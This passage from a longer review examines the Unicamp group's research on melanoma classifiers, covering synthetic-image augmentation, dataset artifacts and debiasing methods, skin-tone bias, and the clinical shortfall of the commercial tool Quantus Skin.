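The group used both ideas in its 2018 ISIC Challenge entry. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the diagnosis task, which had seven classes, 10,015 training images and 1,512 test images. The organisers ranked the 141 submissions by balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the seven classes, and the best submission scored 0.885.

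Bissoto and colleagues submitted three systems, all trained with the four-part augmentation from Perez's study.

| System | Training data | Balanced accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | Challenge images only | 0.803 | 9th |
| 43 models combined by XGBoost, a decision-tree method | External and synthetic images included | 0.732 | 32nd |
| Average of the 8 best models | External and synthetic images included | 0.725 | 39th |

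The drop of almost eight points can't be attributed to the synthetic images alone, because the systems differed in other ways too. They averaged different numbers of models, and the two weaker ones also used external images from several archives and websites, which roughly tripled the training data. The external images could have caused the drop by themselves. In the separate task of outlining lesions, where the team used no synthetic images, external data made its results significantly worse. The test set also favoured models fitted closely to the challenge data, since 1,196 of its 1,512 images came from the same sources as the training images. A fourth system with external images but no synthetic ones would have shown how much each contributed.

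### The 2021 review

The group then tried to get the most out of GAN images, using better generators and far more real data. The results were so noisy that the choice of GAN explained none of the differences between them. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2021), in *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis*, therefore asked the more basic question of whether GAN images improve skin-lesion classifiers at all, and why so many published papers reported that they did.

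They selected 18 earlier papers on GAN augmentation in medical imaging from leading conferences and journals. Ten were about classification and eight about segmentation, and nearly all reported gains. The group's own 2018 study was among them. Reading the methods, Bissoto and colleagues found four recurring flaws:

- The augmented model had better access to data than the baseline, most often because the researchers chose its settings on the test set.
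- The researchers tuned the augmented model more thoroughly.
- The baseline lacked current good practice, such as strong conventional augmentation.
- The researchers ignored random variation, for example by running the experiment only once.

Not every paper had every flaw, but each flaw makes synthetic images look better than they are because it weakens the baseline or allows a lucky run to be mistaken for an improvement.

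The group designed its new experiment to avoid these problems. It compared two GANs that generate images from maps, pix2pixHD and SPADE, with two that generate them from noise, PGAN and StyleGAN2. The real training set held 14,805 images from the 2019 ISIC collection, and the team added synthetic images equal to a quarter, half or all of that number. In some trials it added extra synthetic melanomas to balance the classes. Because the noise-based GANs can produce any number of images, the team also compared choosing them at random, for variety, or by how easily another classifier recognised them. It trained every classifier, including the baseline, with conventional augmentation and averaged the classifier's predictions over 50 altered copies of each test image. It ran each setup ten times.

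On the three dermoscopic test sets (ISIC 2019, ISIC 2020 and the Atlas), synthetic images gave no significant advantage, and results tended to worsen as the team added more of them. On the Atlas's clinical images, most setups improved results significantly. On Dermofit, which also consists of clinical images, the results resembled those on the dermoscopic sets. Using smaller real training sets did not change the overall pattern.

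Bissoto and colleagues summed this up as favourable results "only on out-of-distribution test sets", meaning images unlike the training data. That is true but slightly overstates the benefit, because the Atlas's dermoscopic images also came from outside the training source and showed no improvement. The reliable gain is confined to one collection of clinical photographs, and the researchers could not explain why that collection differed from Dermofit. The 1.3-point gain in 2018 came from tests on the same Atlas dermoscopic images, so it probably depended on the small real training set, the extra images behind PGAN, or chance.

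A single StyleGAN2 training run also took up to a month of computing time on a graphics processor. GANs can copy rulers and other artifacts into their images, and Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, found that theirs strengthened an existing link between black frames and malignancy. The Unicamp group advised other researchers to expect little from GAN augmentation and to test it carefully, but did not reject it outright.

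### Replacing patients' images

Synthetic images might still be useful if they could replace real ones. Privacy law often prevents hospitals from exchanging patients' photographs. A hospital could instead train a GAN on its own archive and share only the generated images, which would make a small loss of accuracy acceptable.

Bissoto and colleagues simulated a hospital that has only a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter or a half of the real training set and receives synthetic StyleGAN2 images from elsewhere. The synthetic images either doubled the hospital's collection or brought it up to the full 14,805. The relevant baseline is training on the hospital's real images alone, since the synthetic images are only useful if they improve on that.

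No setup beat that baseline on the dermoscopic test sets. Three beat it on the Atlas's clinical images, one of them slightly exceeding a classifier trained on the entire real set, and several setups also improved results on Dermofit. The results were thus more consistent across the two clinical collections here than for augmentation, but they did not improve on dermoscopic images, which most of the group's work mainly uses.

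The experiment tested how useful the synthetic images were, but not whether they protected patients' privacy. If a generator reproduces some of its training photographs almost exactly, sharing its output could still expose patients. The group said someone would need to study how much a GAN "remembers" before hospitals could rely on this method.

### Diffusion models since the review

Most newer work uses diffusion models instead of GANs. During training, a program takes a real image *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

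*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *aₜ*) · ε

The number *aₜ* falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step *t* increases, so noise gradually replaces the image. A network learns to estimate the noise in *xₜ*. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps, often guided by a diagnosis or a written description.

These models produce varied images and are easier to train than GANs, but *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that they have rarely been tested systematically on melanoma. Of five studies from 2025 and 2026 that measured the effect on classifiers, none meets all the standards of the 2021 review, although the most recent comes fairly close.

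Weak baselines and single runs are still common. In *LesionGen*, Fayyad, Bayasi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model on images paired with detailed dermatological descriptions. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised accuracy from 65.0% to 65.3% on one test set and from 73.7% to 75.6% on another. With synthetic images alone, accuracy fell to 55.1% and 52.4%. They did not report how much results varied between runs, so the 0.3-point gain could easily be noise. Their classifier also started from random weights and used only flips as augmentation, though the Unicamp experiments had shown how much pretraining matters.

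In *SkinGenBench*, Pritam, O and Jain (2025) reported much larger gains from both a GAN and a diffusion model. Their best network's F1 score for melanoma, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.74 to 0.88 with GAN images and to 0.87 with diffusion images. But the published sensitivities do not seem to come from the same test images. Those without synthetic data correspond to whole numbers of lesions out of 313 melanomas, while those with synthetic data correspond to whole numbers out of 613. The simplest explanation is that about 300 generated melanomas ended up in the test set. If so, the higher scores partly measure how well the classifier recognises synthetic lesions, not how well it would detect melanoma in patients.

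*DermaFlux* (Galanakis, Koliousis and Zafeiriou, 2026) has the same problem as PGAN in 2018, unequal access to data, on a larger scale. It generates images with a rectified flow, a relative of diffusion that learns a direct path from noise to image. Adding synthetic images to 5,000 real ones raised one classifier's accuracy from 71.3% to 76.1%, averaged over five runs. However, the generator had learned from about 500,000 images, a hundred times as many as the baseline classifier. The method could be useful to a clinic that can obtain the generator but not the photographs, but the result does not show that synthetic images create information beyond what the real ones contain. The test images also came from the same collections as the generator's training images, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method would work at a new clinic.

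Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, did test across collections, using clinical photographs of varied skin tones. Their baseline had conventional augmentation, and their main experiment used five-fold cross-validation. When they trained on the DDI collection and tested on another, Fitzpatrick17k, synthetic images raised accuracy from 60.5% to 74.4%. In the opposite direction, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 75.2%, even with real images included. The test sets were very small. The paper gives 55 test images for Fitzpatrick17k, but its percentages fit 43, which would make the improvement six more correct answers. As in the 2021 review, synthetic images helped on one outside collection and not on the other.

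Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) ran the strongest test so far in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*. Their diffusion model and classifiers learned from the same 8,012 real images, which removes the unfair advantage. They generated 275,472 synthetic lesions, added 8,012 of them to the real set, and repeated the selection 30 times for each selection method. They kept the 2018 ISIC test set aside until the end. They scored the classifiers by F2, which is like F1 but gives more weight to sensitivity, and averaged it over seven diagnoses.

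| Training images | Average F2 |
|---|---|
| Real only (one run) | 0.515 |
| Real + random synthetic images | 0.556 |
| Real + images from the generator setting with the best standard quality score | 0.570 |
| Real + images chosen by the team's own algorithm | 0.584 to 0.587 |

Every run with synthetic images beat the real-only run. This is better evidence for synthetic dermoscopic images than the 2021 review found for GANs, but the baseline is again the weak point. The team trained it only once, so nobody knows how much its score would vary. They also froze the pretrained network and trained only its last layer, although the Unicamp group had found in early experiments that fine-tuning the whole network works better. A stronger baseline might leave less room for improvement. Adding 20,000 synthetic images did no better than adding 8,012, and the advantage of the team's selection algorithm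 did not carry over to a second network, ResNet-50. The team also did not report separate results for the 316 test images from outside institutions.

The study also examined the privacy question that the Unicamp group had left open. Kumarasinghe and colleagues used repeat photographs of real lesions to decide when two images are too similar. At a strict similarity threshold, where 96% of the matching real pairs showed the same lesion, only seven of the 275,472 synthetic images matched a training photograph. But that threshold missed about 90% of the true pairs, so it could also miss many copies. Both methods of choosing better images for the classifier picked images closer to real patients' photographs than random selection did. A hospital that shares the most useful synthetic images may therefore give its patients less privacy.

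## Classifiers that work with the lesion hidden, and what that means for patients

A high AUC shows that a classifier ranks the lesions in a test set well, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the classifier uses. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues tested this by hiding the lesion. A network that relied only on the lesion should then have scored about 50%. The scores stayed well above that, and the group spent the next four years looking for the cause and ways to correct it.

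### Covering the lesion

The team compared each original image with three altered versions. In the first, the lesion's pixels were black but its outline was still visible. In the second, a black rectangle covered the lesion and its border. In the third, the rectangle measured at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. The team fine-tuned a separate Inception-v4 network on each of the four versions and tested it on the same version of the test images. It used 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC Challenge, split ten times into training and test sets. In a harder test, it trained on all the ISIC images and tested on 872 dermoscopic images from the Atlas.

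Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with the same background in every image, replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUCs in per cent.

| Version | ISIC | ISIC, uniform background | ISIC to Atlas | ISIC to Atlas, uniform background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
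| Lesion black, outline visible | 77.3 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 77.1 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Rectangle over most of the image | 71.1 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 64.1 |

Blacking out the lesion lowered the AUC by 9 to 11 points, so the networks were using it, but they still ranked lesions far better than chance without it. Hiding the outline as well made almost no difference on the original backgrounds, although an irregular border is one of the classic signs of melanoma. When the team trained and tested a network on completely black images, the AUC was 50%, the level expected by chance.

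The 2019 study concluded that the most heavily covered images contained no clinical information, and that the networks must be relying on patterns introduced when the photographs were taken. That goes a little too far, because the team centred the rectangle on the lesion, which revealed its position. If a lesion was too big for the 250-pixel square, the team enlarged the rectangle to cover it, which also revealed its size. The smaller rectangles revealed the size of every lesion.

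In the uniform-background images, almost nothing varies except the rectangle, yet the AUC was about 67% with the fitted rectangle and 60% to 64% with the large one. The 2020 study also found that networks trained on covered images treated them as similar largely based on the size and position of the lesion. Size is a sign of melanoma, but it is unreliable in these collections because the photographs have no common scale.

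The rectangle explains only part of the classifiers' performance, because the original background added 7 to 11 points in the most heavily covered images. Bissoto and colleagues accepted that the skin around a lesion may hold some legitimate information, but a thin rim of healthy skin seems unlikely to hold that much information about a mole.

In the 2019 study, the team also gave the networks more medical information, using the ISIC maps of dermoscopic patterns. They trained networks on the maps alone, on the original colours of the mapped areas, and on the whole image with the map as an extra channel. None did better than networks trained on the ordinary image, and the first two did worse than networks trained on images with the lesion hidden. Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the datasets prevent networks from learning useful medical patterns. This evidence is weaker than that from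 the covering experiment, because the maps are coarse and a network may already extract from the photograph whatever a map could add.

### The comparison with 157 dermatologists

The result was shocking partly because the networks, with most of the image covered, scored a higher AUC (71%) than dermatologists had in an earlier study by another team (67%). In that study, 157 German dermatologists judged 100 dermoscopic images, 20 of them melanomas, in an online questionnaire.

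However, the doctors and the networks judged different images, and scores depend heavily on the images. On the Atlas, the seven-point checklist, in which a doctor adds up points for dermoscopic patterns, reaches an AUC of 91.7%. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to the Atlas being a teaching collection, which probably favours clear examples. That is also a reason not to compare Atlas results with the dermatologists' 67%.

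Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, tested a network on the dermatologists' images, with the lesions visible. It scored 85.3% on the dermoscopic images, against 67.1% for the doctors. On a matching set of 100 clinical images, the doctors scored 76.9% and the network 74.4%. The dermoscopic images came from the ISIC Archive, as did the network's training data, which gave the network an advantage. The doctors also had only the images, without the patients' histories. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei warned against reading much into the result.

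Brazilian news outlets compared the software's 86% with the dermatologists' 67%. The 86% was probably the 86.3% for whole ISIC images in the 2019 study. If so, the press used that figure to show software beating doctors, even though the experiment it came from gave reason to distrust such figures.

### Searching for the cause

For the 2020 study, the team labeled all 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images by hand for seven kinds of artifact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. Even with 90% of an ISIC image covered, networks detected these artifacts with AUCs ranging from 71% for gel bubbles to 98% for patches.

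No single artifact correlated more than modestly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined many weak clues, but Bissoto and colleagues thought the main causes were more likely to be things people cannot see, such as slight differences in equipment or procedure. If they are right, removing the visible artifacts can solve only part of the problem.

Progress was also hard to measure, because a spurious correlation that holds in both the training and the test images raises the score, so a network that ignores it can look worse. The team therefore built "trap sets", in which artifacts and diagnoses have opposite correlations in training and testing. For example, if rulers mostly appear with melanomas in training, they mostly appear with benign lesions in the test, so a network that relies on rulers will fail.

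The team tried to make its networks unlearn the artifacts with an existing method called Learning Not to Learn. The early layers of the network feed one classifier for the diagnosis and seven small ones for the artifacts. Each classifier learns its own task, but the early layers receive the artifact classifiers' feedback with its sign reversed. Training adjusts their weights to reduce

*L*(diagnosis) − 0.3 · *L*(artifacts)

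where *L* is the size of the error. The early layers should therefore keep features that help with the diagnosis and lose those that reveal an artifact. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with uniform backgrounds, giving AUCs in per cent.

| Network and method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
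| ResNet-18, uniform background | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| ResNet-18, unlearning | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| Inception-v4, ordinary | 52.6 | 78.5 | 63.4 |
| Inception-v4, uniform background | 55.8 | 72.4 | – |
| ResNet-152, unlearning | 54.5 | 78.4 | 70.1 |

With ResNet-18, unlearning raised the AUC by 3.8 points on dermoscopic Atlas images. The 2.4-point gain on clinical images is no larger than the variation between runs. On the trap test, the network went from worse than chance to roughly chance. The 70.1% for ResNet-152 is higher, but the table has no ordinary ResNet-152 for comparison. Uniform backgrounds helped more on the trap test but lowered the scores on the Atlas. The team also tried a larger training set and deeper artifact classifiers, but neither helped, and they concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem.

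### Later attempts to remove the bias

The next two studies got much better results on trap sets. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) used larger trap sets, made from the 2019 ISIC images, with an adjustable level of bias. In a random split, the correlation between rulers and malignancy was about 0.15. At the highest level of bias, it was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. The correlation for gel bubbles, however, hardly changed.

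Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so a network can do well by learning what holds for most of them. The team instead used GroupDRO, which minimises the error of the group with the worst results:

min*θ* max*g* E*g*[*L*(*θ*)]

Here *θ* is the network's weights, and E*g* is the average over the images in group *g*. Each group had one combination of artifacts and one diagnosis, such as benign lesions with a ruler and dark corners. Seven artifacts and two diagnoses allow 256 groups, of which just over 90 contained training images. A network that treats rulers as a sign of melanoma does badly on benign lesions with rulers, so GroupDRO pushes it to rely on other features.

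The team also altered the test images with a procedure called NoiseCrop, which replaces everything outside the lesion with random coloured noise, then enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. Enlarging it removes its position and apparent size as clues. NoiseCrop requires an outline of every lesion.

The following year, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, replaced the outline with a few marked points. A user marks some points on the lesion and an equal number on the background or on artifacts. The network's last layer consists of many channels, each of which responds to certain features in different parts of the image. For each channel *c*, the program computes

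*S*(*c*) = α · *P*(*c*) − (1 − α) · *N*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the sum of the channel's responses at the lesion points, *N*(*c*) is the sum at the other points, and α sets their relative weight. The program keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and computes the diagnosis from what remains. The network needs no retraining. The table shows the results on the most biased trap sets.

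| Method | Study | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | both | 58 |
| GroupDRO | 2022 | 68 |
| Ordinary training, NoiseCrop | both | 72 to 73 |
| GroupDRO, NoiseCrop | 2022 | 74 |
| Ordinary training, one lesion point and one background point | 2023 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary training, one lesion point and one artifact point | 2023 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary training, 20 lesion points and 20 artifact points | 2023 | 75.0 |

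An ordinary network that scored 58% on the original pictures scored over 72% once NoiseCrop had removed their backgrounds. It must have learned useful features of the lesion even from heavily biased data, but artifacts overrode them when both were present. Another of the group's papers, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), also found that networks learn robust features from such data. Developers may therefore be able to improve an existing network without new training data.

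Results on outside images were less encouraging. The 2022 study tested its methods on four other sets: PH2, the smartphone photographs of PAD-UFES-20, and the Atlas's dermoscopic and clinical images. GroupDRO with NoiseCrop had a consistent advantage only on PAD-UFES-20. GroupDRO by itself helped on PH2 and, when the training data were heavily biased, on the clinical Atlas images. Ordinary training worked best on the dermoscopic Atlas images.

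Bissoto and colleagues noticed that the improvements came mainly where the test images had the same artifacts as the training images. PH2 has similar dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has similar ink marks, while the Atlas has rulers of a different style. The networks had apparently learned to ignore particular artifacts without getting better at judging lesions in general. The 2023 study tested its method only on ISIC 2019 images, so it does not show whether marking points would help on images from a new clinic. Someone would also have to mark every image, although marking two points takes little time.

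Bissoto has since worked on finding biases that nobody has annotated. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a program that searches for groups of images on which a classifier does badly. In one skin-lesion collection it found 738 images, 17 of them malignant, on which accuracy was 5%. The classifier must have misclassified at least 680 of the group's 721 benign lesions as malignant. Grouping the images by recorded features such as lesion area or colour did not reveal the problem.

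### Dark skin

Researchers know about skin-colour bias but often cannot measure it, because the ISIC images have no skin-tone labels. They estimate the tone from healthy skin in the picture and convert it to the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (very dark). Using this method, *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) found that types I to III made up over 82% of 17,728 ISIC images, and types V and VI made up 7.9%.

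These estimates are rough because lighting changes the apparent colour. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's method came within one type of the human label for only 61% of the photographs in one collection, and it classed too many ISIC images as type VI. The two studies also use different cutoffs between types V and VI.

Brazilian data do not fill the gap. According to *LesionTABE* (2026), PAD-UFES-20 has 1,090 malignant lesions with a recorded skin type, and only six are from patients with type V or VI. Each of those six that a classifier misses lowers its sensitivity for dark skin by 17 percentage points, so the dataset cannot show whether a classifier works for these patients.

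Melanoma is much rarer in Black people than in white people, but more often fatal. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite 1.0 case per 100,000 Black people and 23.5 per 100,000 white people, with ten-year survival of 73% for Black patients and 88% for white patients. Late diagnosis is one reason for the lower survival. Melanoma in Black people also often develops on the palms, the soles or under the nails, where doctors and patients seldom look.

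In *The Day I Discovered I Was Collaborating on a Eugenics Project*, an essay written with other researchers, Avila describes how a dermatologist advised her to leave out images of these areas because they were "confusing samples". When she later learned what this meant for Black patients, she cried with anger. The essay, which grew out of a conversation on the anthropology podcast Mundaréu (2023), does not claim that the dermatologist meant harm.

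A hospital in Seville made a similar choice because it lacked data. *Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish news organisation Civio, reports that only two or three of the roughly 150 melanomas the hospital diagnoses each year are of this type. The hospital's researchers removed them from the training data because the system failed when they were included, and estimated that collecting enough would take about 50 years. They say openly that nobody should use the system on such lesions, which makes the exclusion easier to defend.

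Unicamp lists two awards to Avila for work on this problem, a Google award in 2022 for "Dark Skin Matters" and a L'Oréal award in 2025 for "Black Skin Matters". Neither project appears to have published results on dark skin. The Google award helped fund the 2023 study on marked points, but that study deals with artifacts and gives no results by skin tone.

Other groups' findings vary. When Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained a network on skin types I and II, its AUC was 87.2% on types III and IV and 83.5% on types V and VI. Making it unlearn skin tone raised both scores and narrowed the gap from 3.7 to 3.0 points. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) found much larger gaps in sensitivity across three networks, of 10 to 26 points when skin tones were split into three groups and 20 to 35 points when they were split into six. Some of that increase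 may be chance, since smaller groups give noisier results. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) cites earlier studies with gaps of 10 to 35 points in favour of light skin.

This disagreement is not surprising, because the test sets include so few cancers on dark skin. For the same reason, the smaller gaps are not reassuring. More balanced data would help researchers measure the problem but may not solve it. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) found that classifiers could still be biased after training on equal numbers of images from each skin-tone group. Training a separate model for each group raised every group's AUC.

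### From image collections to patients

According to Avila's essay, the group has no software yet, and she sees no point in developing any until its models work for everyone. She reports that the models classify melanomas and benign lesions with over 95% accuracy but does not specify the test set. The group's main experiments all used existing image collections, so they provide no direct evidence of how well the models would work on new patients.

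Other teams' results suggest the difference could be large. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) tested three top-placed challenge models on a second dataset. All three did worse there, and the third-placed model was no longer significantly better than a simple baseline. In *Contrastive Meta-Domain Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification*, Mota, Cunha and colleagues trained a network on dermoscopic images and applied it to the smartphone photographs of PAD-UFES-20, where it classified only 35% correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on some of those photographs raised accuracy to 71%, and the team's own method, which also makes the dermoscopic images look more like the photographs, raised it to 88%. To get such an improvement, a clinic would need labelled photographs of its own patients.

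One commercial tool with similar training data has already reached a public health service. Quantus Skin was trained on about 56,000 ISIC images and then on images of 513 patients, all white, at a hospital in Madrid. Civio reports that the Basque health service awarded Transmural Biotech, the company that makes Quantus Skin, a €1.6 million contract for medical-imaging software. The contract required sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. An early study by the company, using online images, gave promising results. Dermatologists at the Madrid hospital and university researchers then evaluated the tool clinically, with funding and technical help from the company, and found a sensitivity of 69.1% for melanoma and a specificity of 80.2%.

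In the earlier invented population of 10,000 lesions, Quantus Skin would miss 31 of the 100 melanomas and raise about 1,960 false alarms. The hypothetical system in that example missed ten and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

The company's chief executive blamed the result on users not cropping their photographs as instructed, and said accuracy improved after proper cropping. But the doctors in the study were dermatologists who specialise in photographing suspicious lesions, and general practitioners are unlikely to do better. Poor cropping would fit the Unicamp group's finding that networks can detect a lesion's size and position in the frame, although Civio's report does not establish that it was the cause.

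The team that ran the clinical study defended the balance between the two kinds of error, arguing that a screening tool should favour specificity, even if it misses more melanomas, to keep specialists' waiting lists short. Dermatologists whom Civio consulted disagreed. Josep Malvehy, who heads the skin cancer unit at Barcelona's Hospital Clínic, said he would expect a sensitivity of at least 92% to 94%. The study did not examine how skin colour affected the results. As of July 2025, the Basque health service was still testing the tool and said it would decide based on the results.
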